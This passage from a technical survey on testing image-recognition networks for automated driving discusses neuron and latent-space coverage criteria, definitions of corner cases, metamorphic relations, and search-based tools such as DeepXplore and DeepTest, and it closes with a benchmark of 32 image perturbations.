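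Another of their experiments shows how activation classes differ from classes defined by meaning. They altered 1,000 images in seven ways, such as blurring, brightening and rotating them, and compared the neurons that different versions of the same image activated. In one network, the median distance between two versions' sets of active neurons was 0.67, so about two-thirds of the neurons active in either version were active in only one. A blurred and a brightened photograph of the same pedestrian would share a class in the five-attribute ontology but could activate very different neurons.

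The opposite case is more dangerous. If a network has never learned to distinguish a wheelchair from a shopping trolley, images of the two may activate much the same neurons. Once trolleys have been tested, an activation-based measure would then count wheelchair users as tested too.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

A useful coverage target should be neither trivial nor impossible to reach. Sun and colleagues say that a few training images can reach 100% neuron coverage. *DeepXplore* reports that all 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. These reports can both be true because coverage depends on the network and the threshold. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured this dependence with 10,000 test images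 per network. The LeNet networks classified MNIST digits, and the other two classified small colour photographs.

| Network | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 54.8% | 26.2% | 23.8% |
| LeNet, 7 layers | 82.6% | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| VGG, 16 layers | 88.5% | 69.1% | 19.6% |
| ResNet, 54 layers | 99.95% | 83.8% | 20.4% |

With the same images, the ResNet looks almost completely tested at the lowest threshold and mostly untested at the highest. The number of sections per neuron has a similar effect. The ResNet's *k*-multisection coverage was 99.5% with ten sections and 57.7% with 10,000. Nobody has a principled reason to prefer one of these settings, and a tester who finds an uncovered neuron doesn't know whether any realistic image would activate it.

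Early studies often tested a criterion by adding error-causing inputs to a test set and checking whether coverage rose. A rise is weak evidence, because adding any image can raise coverage but never lower it. Guo and colleagues list nine studies with this design and five that kept the size of the test set constant. They report that Yan et al. (2024) compared sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples, and found a positive correlation with error detection for surprise coverage but not for criteria based on neuron outputs. Surprise coverage measures how much the activations on a test input differ from those on the training data, divides the scale into intervals, and counts the intervals that the tests reach.

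Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, tested whether raising coverage deliberately makes a test set better. They took two established adversarial attacks, which alter an image until the network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewards higher neuron coverage. They then measured how many defects the generated images exposed, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the possible classes. The measure of evenness is

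$$\frac{-\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c}{\log |C|}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of test images that the network assigns to class $c$, and $|C|$ is the number of classes. It is 1 if all ten digits come up equally often and 0.70 if only five of them do.

In most configurations, higher coverage was associated with fewer defects, less natural images and more uneven predictions. Some drop in defects is expected, because adding a coverage goal to an attack constrains its search for defects. The result therefore doesn't show that a varied set of real photographs becomes worse as its coverage rises. But it is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal when generating tests, since adding the coverage term made even the predictions less varied.

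Other comparisons had similar results. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared DeepHunter, a generator guided by coverage, with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. DeepHunter was less effective at finding errors, and the networks' quality did not rise with coverage when they were retrained on its images. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison with more datasets and networks. According to Guo and colleagues, it confirmed these results and found that retraining on images from one generator did not fix the errors found by the other. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with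 established measures of robustness and found that the correlation was limited.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that early tools that maximised coverage probably found so many errors because of how they searched. Adversarial examples are common throughout the finely divided space that these criteria define, while natural images are sparse in it. A program that changes pixels to reach new sections of that space will therefore find many errors whether or not coverage is a good guide to them.

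The evidence comes mostly from simple tasks. Of the 89 papers in the survey, 64 used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and nine used images from the Udacity driving challenge. Guo and colleagues also describe vision transformers, a newer type of image network, as largely unexplored. Even so, the measure's poor results on digits are a reason not to rely on it for street scenes.

### What defenders of structural criteria reply

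One objection is that error counts are the wrong basis for comparison. An adversarial attack is designed only to find wrong outputs, whereas a coverage-guided generator is meant to exercise parts of the network that other tests leave inactive. Twenty different faults may well be more useful to a developer than a thousand variations of one. This is a fair objection to the comparisons with gradient attacks, but it doesn't address the finding by Harel-Canada and colleagues that predictions became less varied.

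Sun and colleagues accept that neuron coverage is too weak and base their criteria on relations between layers instead. On ten small MNIST networks, their generator reached sign-sign coverage of 87% to 100%, and 6% to 19% of its test pairs were adversarial examples. The search looked for images very close to correctly labelled ones, where adversarial examples are likely, so these percentages don't separate the effect of the criterion from that of the search.

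In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) measure coverage of only the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions. They group these neurons' typical outputs into clusters and count the combinations of clusters that the tests reach. They report that this measure reflects the semantic diversity of a test set. NeuraL Coverage, a criterion from 2023, uses the variation of all the neurons in a layer and the correlations between them. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute it in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, a critical review of the paper that introduced it.

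A more modest defence treats coverage as a diagnostic tool. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a program that reports six kinds of coverage, partly so that developers can inspect a network's internals during testing. Most of the criticism doesn't apply to this use, because developers can inspect a network this way without assuming that high coverage means it is well tested. Guo and colleagues want to keep the general approach but replace its targets with ones tied to a purpose, such as regions where the network is sensitive to small changes or has low confidence.

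### Learning the factors from images

A third option, between hand-written attributes and neurons, is to train a generative model to learn how the images vary. The usual choice is a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent codes, and a decoder network reconstructs the image from them. Training also pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution, so that codes drawn at random from that distribution should decode into plausible images. For handwritten digits, one code might control the slant and another the thickness of the stroke.

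If the tester divides each code into intervals, the code becomes an attribute with a few values, and *k*-way coverage applies as it does to an ontology. Ten codes with five intervals each have 1,125 pairs of values, and each image covers 45 of them. The method examines only the inputs, so the coverage figure doesn't change when developers retrain the network under test.

Guo and colleagues trace this idea to a 2020 criterion by Byun et al. and describe how Dola et al. developed it into input distribution coverage in 2023. Dola's team added a detector that removes images too unlike the training data. Without it, a test set could gain coverage from meaningless noise, as it can under neuron boundary coverage. They also removed noisy codes that carry no useful information about the image, and counted only feasible combinations. They compared the measure with mutation testing, in which testers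 make small changes to a network and count how many their tests detect. Guo and colleagues report that existing ways of making these changes often ignore the diversity of features in the inputs.

CIT4DNN generates tests by selecting the same kind of combinations of latent values and decoding them into new images, so it can fill a coverage gap as well as report it. The evaluation used feature maps, grids whose cells stand for combinations of visible features, to measure how varied the images were. It counted the cells that the images filled and measured how widely those cells were spread. Guo and colleagues caution that black-box criteria, which don't look inside the tested network, remain largely confined to computer vision and classification. A street scene with several pedestrians is much harder for a generative model to produce than a single digit.

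The learned factors also may not correspond to anything a safety engineer would name. One code may mix snow with a bright sky because the two often occurred together in the training images. The axes are partly arbitrary, since a standard normal distribution looks the same after any rotation. Suppose a model has two codes, each divided at ±0.43 into three equally likely intervals, and three test images have the values (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, −1). They cover all six intervals. If another model produces the same images but its axes are rotated by 45°, the values become (1.41, 0), (0, 0) and (−1.41, 0), which cover only four of the six intervals, or 67%.

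The model may also fail to capture the details that matter most for safety, because it is trained to reconstruct the whole image accurately and a distant pedestrian occupies very few pixels. The filter for unusual images may discard a valid photograph of a wheelchair user if the training data contained no wheelchair users.

### What each kind of coverage can detect

Semantic coverage can detect a gap that the training and test data share. Even if neither dataset has an image of a pedestrian in snow at night, the ontology still contains that class, so the tester knows what to photograph. Neuron ranges and latent codes come from the training data, so coverage measured with them may not reveal the gap.

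Measures that use activations or latent codes can detect differences that the ontology doesn't describe. Even if an image of a carnival costume already covers the class for unusual clothing, an image of a foil blanket may produce activations far from any in training, and its high surprise would flag it for the tester. Latent codes could also reveal that every image in a class has the same kind of background, even if nobody has tagged backgrounds.

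## What counts as a corner case

A network can fail even when its test set has full semantic coverage. Engineers call many of the inputs on which it fails corner cases, but they use the term in several incompatible ways. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) noted that the term had no universally accepted definition, and researchers have proposed more definitions since. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) uses it for "unexpected and possibly dangerous situations". Most engineers would accept that phrase, but it doesn't help a tester decide whether a particular image qualifies.

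### Five definitions

Many testers call any input on which the network errs a corner case. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) adopt this definition in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*. They include unexpected behaviour as well as wrong answers, and find the same usage in the work on DeepXplore and DeepTest. By this definition, an image is a corner case only for a particular network, and it may stop being one after retraining.

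An older meaning comes from hardware and software testing. The permitted ranges of two parameters, such as temperature and voltage, form a rectangle, and a test at a corner sets both to their limits. By extension, a corner case is a rare combination of values, each of which may be ordinary. Houben and colleagues attribute this usage to, among others, Koopman, Kane and Black, who work on safety arguments for autonomous vehicles. Heidecker (2022), in *Detecting Corner Case in the Context of Highly Automated Driving*, similarly counts data as a corner case if it appears very rarely or not at all in a dataset.

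Whether a scene is rare depends on how finely the ontology describes it. If an ontology has 20 independent attributes, and the most common value of each occurs in 80% of images, the most common full combination occurs in only $0.8^{20} \approx 1.2\%$ of images. Nearly every scene is therefore a rare combination when all 20 attributes count.

Bolte and colleagues define a corner case as a relevant kind of object, in a relevant location, that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture is unpredictable but usually irrelevant to driving, and a pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path may be irrelevant too. Bolte and colleagues leave out predictable events because they expect the driving system to respond to those adequately.

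One proposed detector uses a network to predict the next video frame from the previous ones. The detector subtracts the actual frame from the prediction, and a large difference indicates something unexpected. A second network labels every pixel with one of 19 kinds of object, eight of which count as relevant (people, riders and six kinds of vehicle). The detector combines the two results into a score between 0 and 1.

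In Bolte and colleagues' definition, "predict" refers to what happens next in the video. Houben and colleagues describe the same definition as covering situations in which a detector fails to find relevant objects at relevant locations. Their description would include a detector missing a person who stands still at the kerb, but Bolte and colleagues' wording does not, because that person is predictable.

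For classifiers, *Corner case data description and detection* (2021) defines the term by what happens under a small perturbation. An input $x$ with correct label $y$ is a corner case if there is a change $\delta$, no larger than some limit $\varepsilon$, for which

$$f(x + \delta) \neq y$$

where $f$ is the network. Since $\delta$ can be zero, this includes inputs that the network already gets wrong, as well as those it gets right by a narrow margin.

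Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, refer only to the training data. A new image $x$ with label $y$ is a corner case if

$$P_D(x, y) \approx 0$$

where $P_D$ is the distribution of images and labels in the training data. They distinguish two types. A *semantic* corner case has an unfamiliar object in an otherwise familiar image, such as an aeroplane on a street. A *co-variate* corner case has familiar objects but a different overall appearance, such as fog when all the training images show good weather.

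No two photographs are identical, so the tester also needs to estimate how densely the training data surround a new image. Schmidt and colleagues propose several methods, including measuring the distance to the nearest training images in the network's internal representations. Different methods may well classify the same image differently. Under this definition, foggy images also stop being corner cases once developers train the network on fog, even if it still fails to detect people in them.

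Some researchers also use "corner case" for faults outside perception. In *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021) look for failures in a car's decisions. They train the other vehicles in a traffic simulation to drive aggressively, which makes crashes more likely.

### Related terms

The allowed ranges of temperature and voltage form a rectangle, in which an edge case has one parameter at its limit and a corner case has both. Few people who work on automated driving keep to this distinction. Many use "edge case" for any rare situation that needs special attention in the design, or treat the two terms as synonyms.

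"Outlier", "anomaly" and "out-of-distribution input" usually describe the data rather than the network's performance. Houben and colleagues observe that researchers often use the terms interchangeably for samples unrepresentative of the training data. Bolte and colleagues distinguish anomalies, which depart from normal behaviour, from novelties, which are only new to the model. Ordinary winter snow is a novelty but not an anomaly for a network trained only on summer images. The network may handle an image of snow correctly and still fail on one that closely resembles its training data.

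An adversarial example counts as a corner case under the definitions based on errors and on perturbations. It need not be a rare combination of attribute values, because the perturbation changes none of them. Houben and colleagues suggest that resistance to adversarial attacks may matter more for security than for safety, whereas resistance to common disturbances, such as changes in the weather, is highly relevant to safety.

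### Three hard examples

Suppose a pedestrian detector is tested on people walking at a steady pace. It always misses people pushing bicycles across city streets, a common sight. It detects a person in a dinosaur costume crossing a motorway in the snow. It misses a woman in a dark coat, in full view on a clear day in town, although it detects nearly everyone like her.

| Definition | People pushing bicycles, always missed | Dinosaur costume, found | Woman in dark coat, missed |
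|---|---|---|---|
| The network errs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rare combination of values | No | Yes | No |
| Unpredictable relevant object in a relevant place | No | No | No |
| Wrong answer after a small perturbation | Yes | Depends on the limit | Yes |
| Nearly absent from the training data | Only if the data lack them | Yes | No |

Bolte and colleagues' definition excludes all three because steady walking is predictable. The definition is reasonable for a system that warns about sudden events, but a poor basis for testing a detector that fails to see people in the road.

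If an image counts as a corner case whenever a perturbation no larger than $\varepsilon$ causes an error, the classification depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. Adversarial attacks succeed on so many images that a generous limit makes nearly every input a corner case. The size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error is probably more useful as a measure of how close an image is to failure than as a yes-or-no test.

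The choice is then mainly between defining corner cases by error and defining them by rarity. Testers want to find errors, but if every error is a corner case, the term just means "failure", and nobody can list the corner cases before running the network. Rarity can guide test planning before a network exists, but it excludes the people with bicycles, the most worrying of the three examples because a car in town may meet them every day. Houben and colleagues say that rarity does not necessarily characterise corner cases, though rare inputs may still challenge a network.

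It seems best to record separately how common a case is and whether the network fails on it. The bicycles are then "common, fails" and the costume is "rare, passes". The costume is still worth keeping in the test set, since the next version of the network may miss it.

### Five levels, and a layer for the network itself

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts corner cases into five levels, from the easiest to detect in theory to the hardest. It describes several examples of each level as scenes that a team could stage and record.

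| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Pixel values, because of glare, dirt or damage | The car turns west at sunset and the sun blinds the camera |
| Domain | The appearance of the surroundings | Piles of snow line the streets after days of heavy snowfall |
| Object | A kind of object the network has not seen | A person with a wheeled walking frame crosses at a traffic light |
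| Scene | Known objects in an unusual place or number | A tree lies in the street after a storm |
| Scenario | The course of events over several images | A person steps into the road from behind a parked construction trailer |

The levels are useful for checking an ontology. The pedestrian detector's five attributes don't fully describe any of these examples. Even a scene with piles of snow may be labelled "clear", because the weather attribute covers what is falling, not what is on the ground.

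The scheme is less consistent as a definition. Breitenstein and colleagues adopt the wording of Bolte and colleagues, which requires an unpredictable, relevant object. Yet their scheme includes a camera blinded by the sun, which need not involve any relevant object, and "risky scenarios", such as overtaking a cyclist, that resemble situations already observed.

Schmidt and colleagues object that such lists ignore what a network has learned. A traffic jam counts as an anomaly in this literature, although BMW's and Daimler's Level 3 systems, which drive without constant driver supervision, operate only in traffic jams. The researchers also point out that a fallen tree is unusual only if the network's answer depends on where objects are; otherwise it is the same as any other tree. Some scenarios, such as a child hidden by parked cars, test behaviour more than perception, because a careful driver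 slows down before the child is visible.

The five levels describe things that happen in front of the camera or to it, so they do not cover the woman in the dark coat. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker et al., 2021) rearranges and extends the scheme, and also covers radar and lidar. Its sensor layer contains hardware faults and physical effects such as glare, its content layer contains the domain, object and scene levels, and its temporal layer contains scenarios. It adds a layer for corner cases that arise in the software, such as false negatives, and both the woman and the people with bicycles belong there.

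That layer could include every missed object, however unimportant, so testers also need to judge relevance. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, make relevance a matter of degree. They start from intersection over union, a common score for segmentation, and give the errors a weight $w$. If all errors have the same weight, the score is

$$\text{IoU}_w = \frac{TP}{TP + w\,(FP + FN)}$$

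where $TP$ is the number of pixels correctly assigned to a kind of object, $FP$ the number wrongly assigned to it and $FN$ the number missed. In their example, a result that scores 0.47 without weighting drops to 0.37 if it concerns a person close to the car. Their other weights reflect, among other things, the crowdedness of the scene and the time left before a collision.

### Where corner cases lie in the partition

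Some corner cases belong to a class that has no test. For example, the 16 images that cover every pair of values for the pedestrian detector include no heavily hidden person in reflective clothing on a rural road in fog by day. Semantic coverage of pairs is 100%, but measuring it for triples would reveal that "fog, rural, heavy occlusion" is missing. This gap shows only that the network is untested there, so the tester has to photograph or simulate such a person and run the network to learn whether it fails.

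Other corner cases lie in a class that already counts as covered. The woman in the dark coat is in the same class as many people the detector finds. People pushing bicycles are spread over many classes, because the ontology has no attribute for what a person is pushing. A semantic coverage figure based on these five attributes will not reveal either failure, because one-test-per-class coverage relies on the uniformity hypothesis, which is false for these classes.

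Finding corner cases requires a search within the class. The tester can start from an image that the network handles and vary details that the class does not specify, such as the background, the pose or the bicycle. Sampling the class at random also works, but it is slow if few of its images cause failures. Houben and colleagues suggest that an ontology could also help by supplying promising combinations of extreme values.

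A third group of corner cases lies outside the ontology. In early summer, for example, white fluff from poplar seeds can fill the air of a street, but the ontology's only values for weather are clear, rain, snow and fog. Coverage cannot reveal the omission because it counts only listed values, and a search over attributes only recombines them. A search that alters pixels might produce something like drifting seeds, but only by luck. A labeller who has to choose a value may also hide the omission by tagging the image "clear" or "snow", a class that probably counts as covered.

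Developers may find some missing conditions in advance through a structured review such as CV-HAZOP, which uses guide words. To find the rest, they depend on test drives, accident reports and recordings from cars in use. If a condition turns up at random once per 100,000 km on average, a test fleet has a 63% chance of meeting it within that distance and has to drive about 300,000 km for a 95% chance.

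Someone must also notice the condition in the recordings. Bolte and colleagues intend their detector partly for this purpose, to screen large amounts of video and return as much unusual material as the user asks for. But a filter for unusual scenes will probably not flag the woman in the dark coat, because nothing about her is unusual. To notice that the network missed her, the developers need a human label or a second sensor that detected her.

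Once the developers know about the poplar seeds, they can add them as a value of the weather attribute, and any empty new classes then count as gaps in coverage.

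## Altering images and searching for errors

To find corner cases in a class that already counts as covered, a tester can alter an image that the network handles correctly until the output is wrong. The altered images have no labels, so the tester also needs another way to recognise a wrong output.

### Perturbations and the rules that replace labels

A perturbation is a controlled alteration of an input. To define one, the tester specifies its type, its strength and the permitted range of strengths. A simple change of contrast and brightness, for example, turns each pixel value $p$ into

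$$p' = \alpha p + \beta$$

where $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. Tian and colleagues, whose tool DeepTest examines networks that steer a car, varied $\alpha$ from 1.2 to 3.0 and, separately, $\beta$ from 10 to 100. They also shifted, enlarged, sheared, rotated and blurred images, and added rain and fog with filters from Photoshop.

The permitted range of an alteration matters as much as its type. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so multiplying them by a contrast factor of 3.0 turns every pixel above 85 white. A light coat and the sky behind it may then look identical.

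Adding faint noise to an image does not change its ontology class, but adding fog changes its weather from "clear" to "fog". A tester can therefore fill some empty fog classes by adding fog to photographs taken on clear days, but none of these filters can make a dark coat reflective.

Testers judge the output on an altered image with a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, after a known change to the input. The idea comes from testing ordinary software. If a program $p$ adds two numbers, then $p(a, b)$ must equal $p(a, 0) + p(b, 0)$, and a tester can check this without knowing any correct sum.

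For the pedestrian detector, one relation is that a slightly darker copy of an image should produce the same boxes. Another is that a mirrored copy should produce mirrored boxes. If the detector finds three people in the original and two in the darker copy, at least one output is wrong. The relation alone does not show which, since the third box in the original may have been a false detection. It also misses any error that occurs in both images, such as overlooking a woman in a dark coat before and after the change.

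### When a different output counts as an error

A steering network rarely gives exactly the same angle twice for slightly different images, and small differences are harmless. Tian and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance. An altered image passes if

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{t,i})^2 \le \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human label for original image $i$, $\theta_{t,i}$ is the network's angle for the altered image, and $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses $\lambda$. This form of the rule requires a label for the original image and uses the same label for the altered copy.

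The angles are scaled so that 1 stands for 25 degrees. Chauffeur, one of the three networks in the study, had a mean squared error of 0.06. If that error is on the same scale, $\lambda = 5$ allows a squared error of 0.30, or nearly 14 degrees. If the label is straight ahead and the network steers 10 degrees to the left in added rain, the image passes, while 15 degrees counts as an error.

The number of errors depends heavily on this choice. The table gives the totals for the three networks.

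| $\lambda$ | Single alterations | Fog | Rain | Combinations found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

Tian and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$ for their headline figure of 6,339 errors.

A metamorphic relation can be wrong, because an alteration may change the right answer. Rotating an image by 30 degrees changes the direction of the road in it, so the original steering angle may no longer be correct. Tian and colleagues tried to exclude such cases automatically. They counted errors from a single alteration at a given strength only if the network's mean squared error on the altered images stayed within 0.03 of its error on the originals.

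This filter probably removes many bad rules, but it also removes the alterations that a network handles worst. If a network steered wrongly in nearly every darkened image, its average error would jump and the filter would discard darkening. The remaining errors are exceptions under conditions that the network mostly handles correctly. The filter did not apply to fog, rain or combinations.

The team then inspected the 6,339 reported errors and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms in which the steering was safe. False alarms made up 8% of the errors reported for single alterations, 6% for combinations, 3% for rain and under 1% for fog. These figures are only a rough guide, since the team had built the tool it was checking and calls such an inspection subjective and approximate.

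Thick fog can completely hide a pedestrian 80 metres away. The correct description of the scene still includes the pedestrian, but no detector could find them in the image. It seems best to limit the fog in detection tests to strengths at which a human can still see the pedestrian, and to treat thicker fog as a condition in which the car must slow down or stop. Fog may also require a different speed in a steering test, though it should not change the steering angle.

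### The steps of a search

Testers can try every alteration at every strength when they apply one at a time, but not when they combine many, so they search the combinations instead. They have to choose a seed, the permitted alterations, an objective that measures progress, a rule for accepting an altered image, and a stopping condition.

Suppose a pedestrian detector reports a person when its confidence is at least 0.5. The seed is a photograph in which it detects a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.92. The tester permits small steps of darkening, blur and fog, and the search aims to lower the detector's confidence. In the first round, darkening gives 0.88, blur 0.90 and fog 0.74, so the search continues from the foggy image. Darkening that image gives 0.61, and blurring the result gives 0.47, so the detector misses the pedestrian and the search stops. The search would also stop if it reached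 the limits of the permitted range or completed a set number of runs, such as 100.

This search is greedy because it always takes the step with the greatest immediate benefit. It can therefore miss a combination whose first step makes detection easier. For example, if a little extra contrast raises the confidence to 0.94 but would cause a missed detection when combined with blur, the program never tries the combination. Occasional random steps reduce this problem.

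A tester with access to the network's internals can use the gradient instead of trial and error. The gradient shows how making each pixel slightly brighter would affect the objective. Changing the 6.2 million values of a 1920 × 1080 colour image one at a time would take 6.2 million runs of the network, whereas computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass. *DeepXplore* reports that the two passes together take about 120 milliseconds for a large image classifier that can take seven days to train on the same processor.

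### DeepXplore: making networks disagree

DeepXplore runs several networks built for the same task and looks for an image on which they disagree. If two classify it as a car and the third as a face, at least one is wrong, so the tester can detect an error without labelling the image. Because DeepXplore does not rely on the original label, it allows visible changes to the image, unlike most adversarial attacks.

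The search starts from an unlabelled image that all the networks assign to the same class $c$. The program picks one network $j$ at random and tries to change its answer while the others keep theirs. It also picks a neuron $n$ that no test has activated so far and tries to activate it. Both aims go into one objective:

$$\text{obj}(x) = \sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

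$F_k(x)[c]$ is the confidence of network $k$ that image $x$ belongs to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the chosen neuron. The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how strongly the search pushes down network $j$'s confidence, and $\lambda_2$ sets how much the neuron's output counts.

If three networks are each 90% confident that an image shows a car, the objective with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and without the neuron term is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If changes to the image bring the confidences to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30, the objective rises to 1.35, and the third network may now rank another class higher.

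The program makes these changes by gradient ascent. At each step it calculates the gradient of the objective with respect to the image, adjusts it to satisfy the constraints, and moves the image in that direction:

$$x \leftarrow x + s \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the adjusted gradient and $s$ the step size. When the networks disagree, the program stores the image and goes on to the next seed. The whole run ends when the tests have activated the desired share of neurons.

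The constraints limit the alterations to a few recognisable types. For lighting, the program averages the gradient over the image and makes all pixels brighter or darker by the same amount. For an obstructed lens, it changes only one small rectangle. For dirt, it places several tiny patches, which can only darken the image.

DeepXplore, which appeared in 2017, attracted attention because it found errors so easily. From 2,000 seed inputs per network, it found 827 to 1,968 disagreements for three classifiers of handwritten digits, 1,720 to 1,930 for three steering networks, and 1,969 to 1,996 for three classifiers of everyday photographs. The search took about a second per error on average on a laptop. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left, but turned right into a guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

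The neuron term was meant to make the errors more varied. In three trials on digits, adding it raised measured diversity by 7% to 30% and lowered the number of disagreements by about a tenth. But diversity was measured as the average difference in pixel values between the generated images and their seeds. These images differed from their seeds only in lighting, so a higher score may just mean that they were much darker or brighter, and it is weak evidence for different kinds of error.

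A more serious limit is that DeepXplore cannot find an error that all the networks share. *DeepXplore* argues that this matters little because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. That seems too optimistic where developers use the same public datasets. If none of the training images shows a wheelchair user, every network may miss wheelchair users, and the search will find no disagreement. The paper's own experiments also suggest that shared training data makes errors harder to find. When two digit classifiers differed in 10,000 of their 60,000 training images, the search took 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. It took 616 steps when 100 images differed, and it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps when only one differed.

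### Combining alterations and fuzzing

DeepTest, which followed in 2018, needs only one network. It takes a seed image, chooses two alterations and their strengths at random, and applies both. If the result activates neurons that no earlier test did, the program adds the new image to the test set, uses it as a further seed, and records the two alterations so that it can try them again first. After a set number of attempts that activate no new neurons, it moves on to the next image.

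With 100 seed images, this search produced 254 images that activated 88% of the neurons in part of the Chauffeur network. Applying seven alterations separately, each at ten strengths, produced 7,000 images but activated only 75% of those neurons. The search therefore raises coverage efficiently, but later studies exposed weaknesses in neuron coverage as a measure of test quality. The search also weakens the metamorphic relation, because each accepted image can become the seed for further alterations, and an image may end up far from the original whose label it inherits.

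DeepTest resembles fuzzing, a technique from ordinary software testing in which a program generates many altered inputs and checks for failures. In coverage-guided fuzzing, an altered input that increases coverage becomes a seed for more alterations. Guo and colleagues describe the same loop for neural networks. Coverage helps determine which seeds to alter and how, and the loop ends when coverage reaches a target or the computing budget runs out.

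The tools differ mainly in how they define a new input and a failure. TensorFuzz, which Google researchers released in 2018, treats an input as new if the network's activations on it are far enough from all those recorded before. Its targets included numerical faults, such as a calculation that produces no valid number, which a tester can recognise without labels. DLFuzz looks for wrong classifications. According to Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, it adds noise to a seed both to activate more neurons and to make an error more likely, as judged from the network's output layer.

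Developers can also train on the errors they find. When Tian and colleagues retrained one steering network with images containing artificial fog and rain, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. They split the images from one dataset at random, two-thirds for training and one-third for testing. Neighbouring frames of a drive look nearly alike, so the gain would probably be smaller on a new road. Both sets also used the same fog and rain filters, so the test did not measure how the network would perform in real fog.

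*DeepXplore* reports accuracy gains of up to 3% from adding 100 generated images, labelled by a majority vote of the networks, to the training data. Voting avoids manual labelling, but whenever the majority is wrong, the training data gets a wrong label.

### Thirty-two perturbations on two driving tasks

The early tools each used a handful of alterations. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) set out to compare all the common ones in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They collected 38 types from the literature and removed five that could produce invalid driving images, including rotation and shearing. They also removed zoom blur, which took 96 milliseconds per image and was too slow for a running simulation. They increased each of the remaining 32 until they could no longer understand the scene, set the maximum just below that level,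 and divided the range into five strengths.

In the first task, a network called SegFormer segmented street images from a synthetic dataset and was scored by intersection over union. In the second, a network called DAVE-2 had to keep a simulated car in its lane and control its speed. The team tested each perturbation on ten roads at each of the five strengths, for a total of 50 runs per perturbation. A run failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. The team ran the driving task in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, and trained DAVE-2 in each.

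The table shows averages over the five strengths.

| Perturbation | Segmentation score | Successful runs, Udacity | Successful runs, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright or dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Blending two regions of the image | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
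| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
| Shifting the image | not tested | 20% | 64% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Impulse noise was among the worst perturbations for segmentation but almost harmless for driving. Snow barely affected segmentation but caused 35 of the 50 runs in Udacity to fail. The effect of a perturbation also depends on its strength, which an average doesn't show. The segmentation score under fog averaged 0.56 but fell to 0.29 at the worst level. Despite the paper's general claim that every perturbation exposes failures, zigzag lines caused no failed runs, though they did make the car in Udacity weave more within its lane.

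The two tests in the table used different tasks, networks and images, any of which could explain the different results, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of testing a whole system instead of a component. There are good reasons to expect such an effect. A segmentation score counts every wrong pixel, whereas a car can recover from a brief steering error but can be taken off the road by a small error in the same direction in every frame. A fair comparison would test one network both ways, first measuring its steering errors on recorded images and then letting it drive.

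The comparison between simulators is more direct, but its results also differ. With snow added, 96% of runs succeeded in Donkey Car and 30% in Udacity. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this is probably because of how the simulators move the car, since Udacity models wheel friction and Donkey Car does not. The separately trained networks may also have learned different things. A tester who reports that a driving network is robust to snow should therefore name the simulator.

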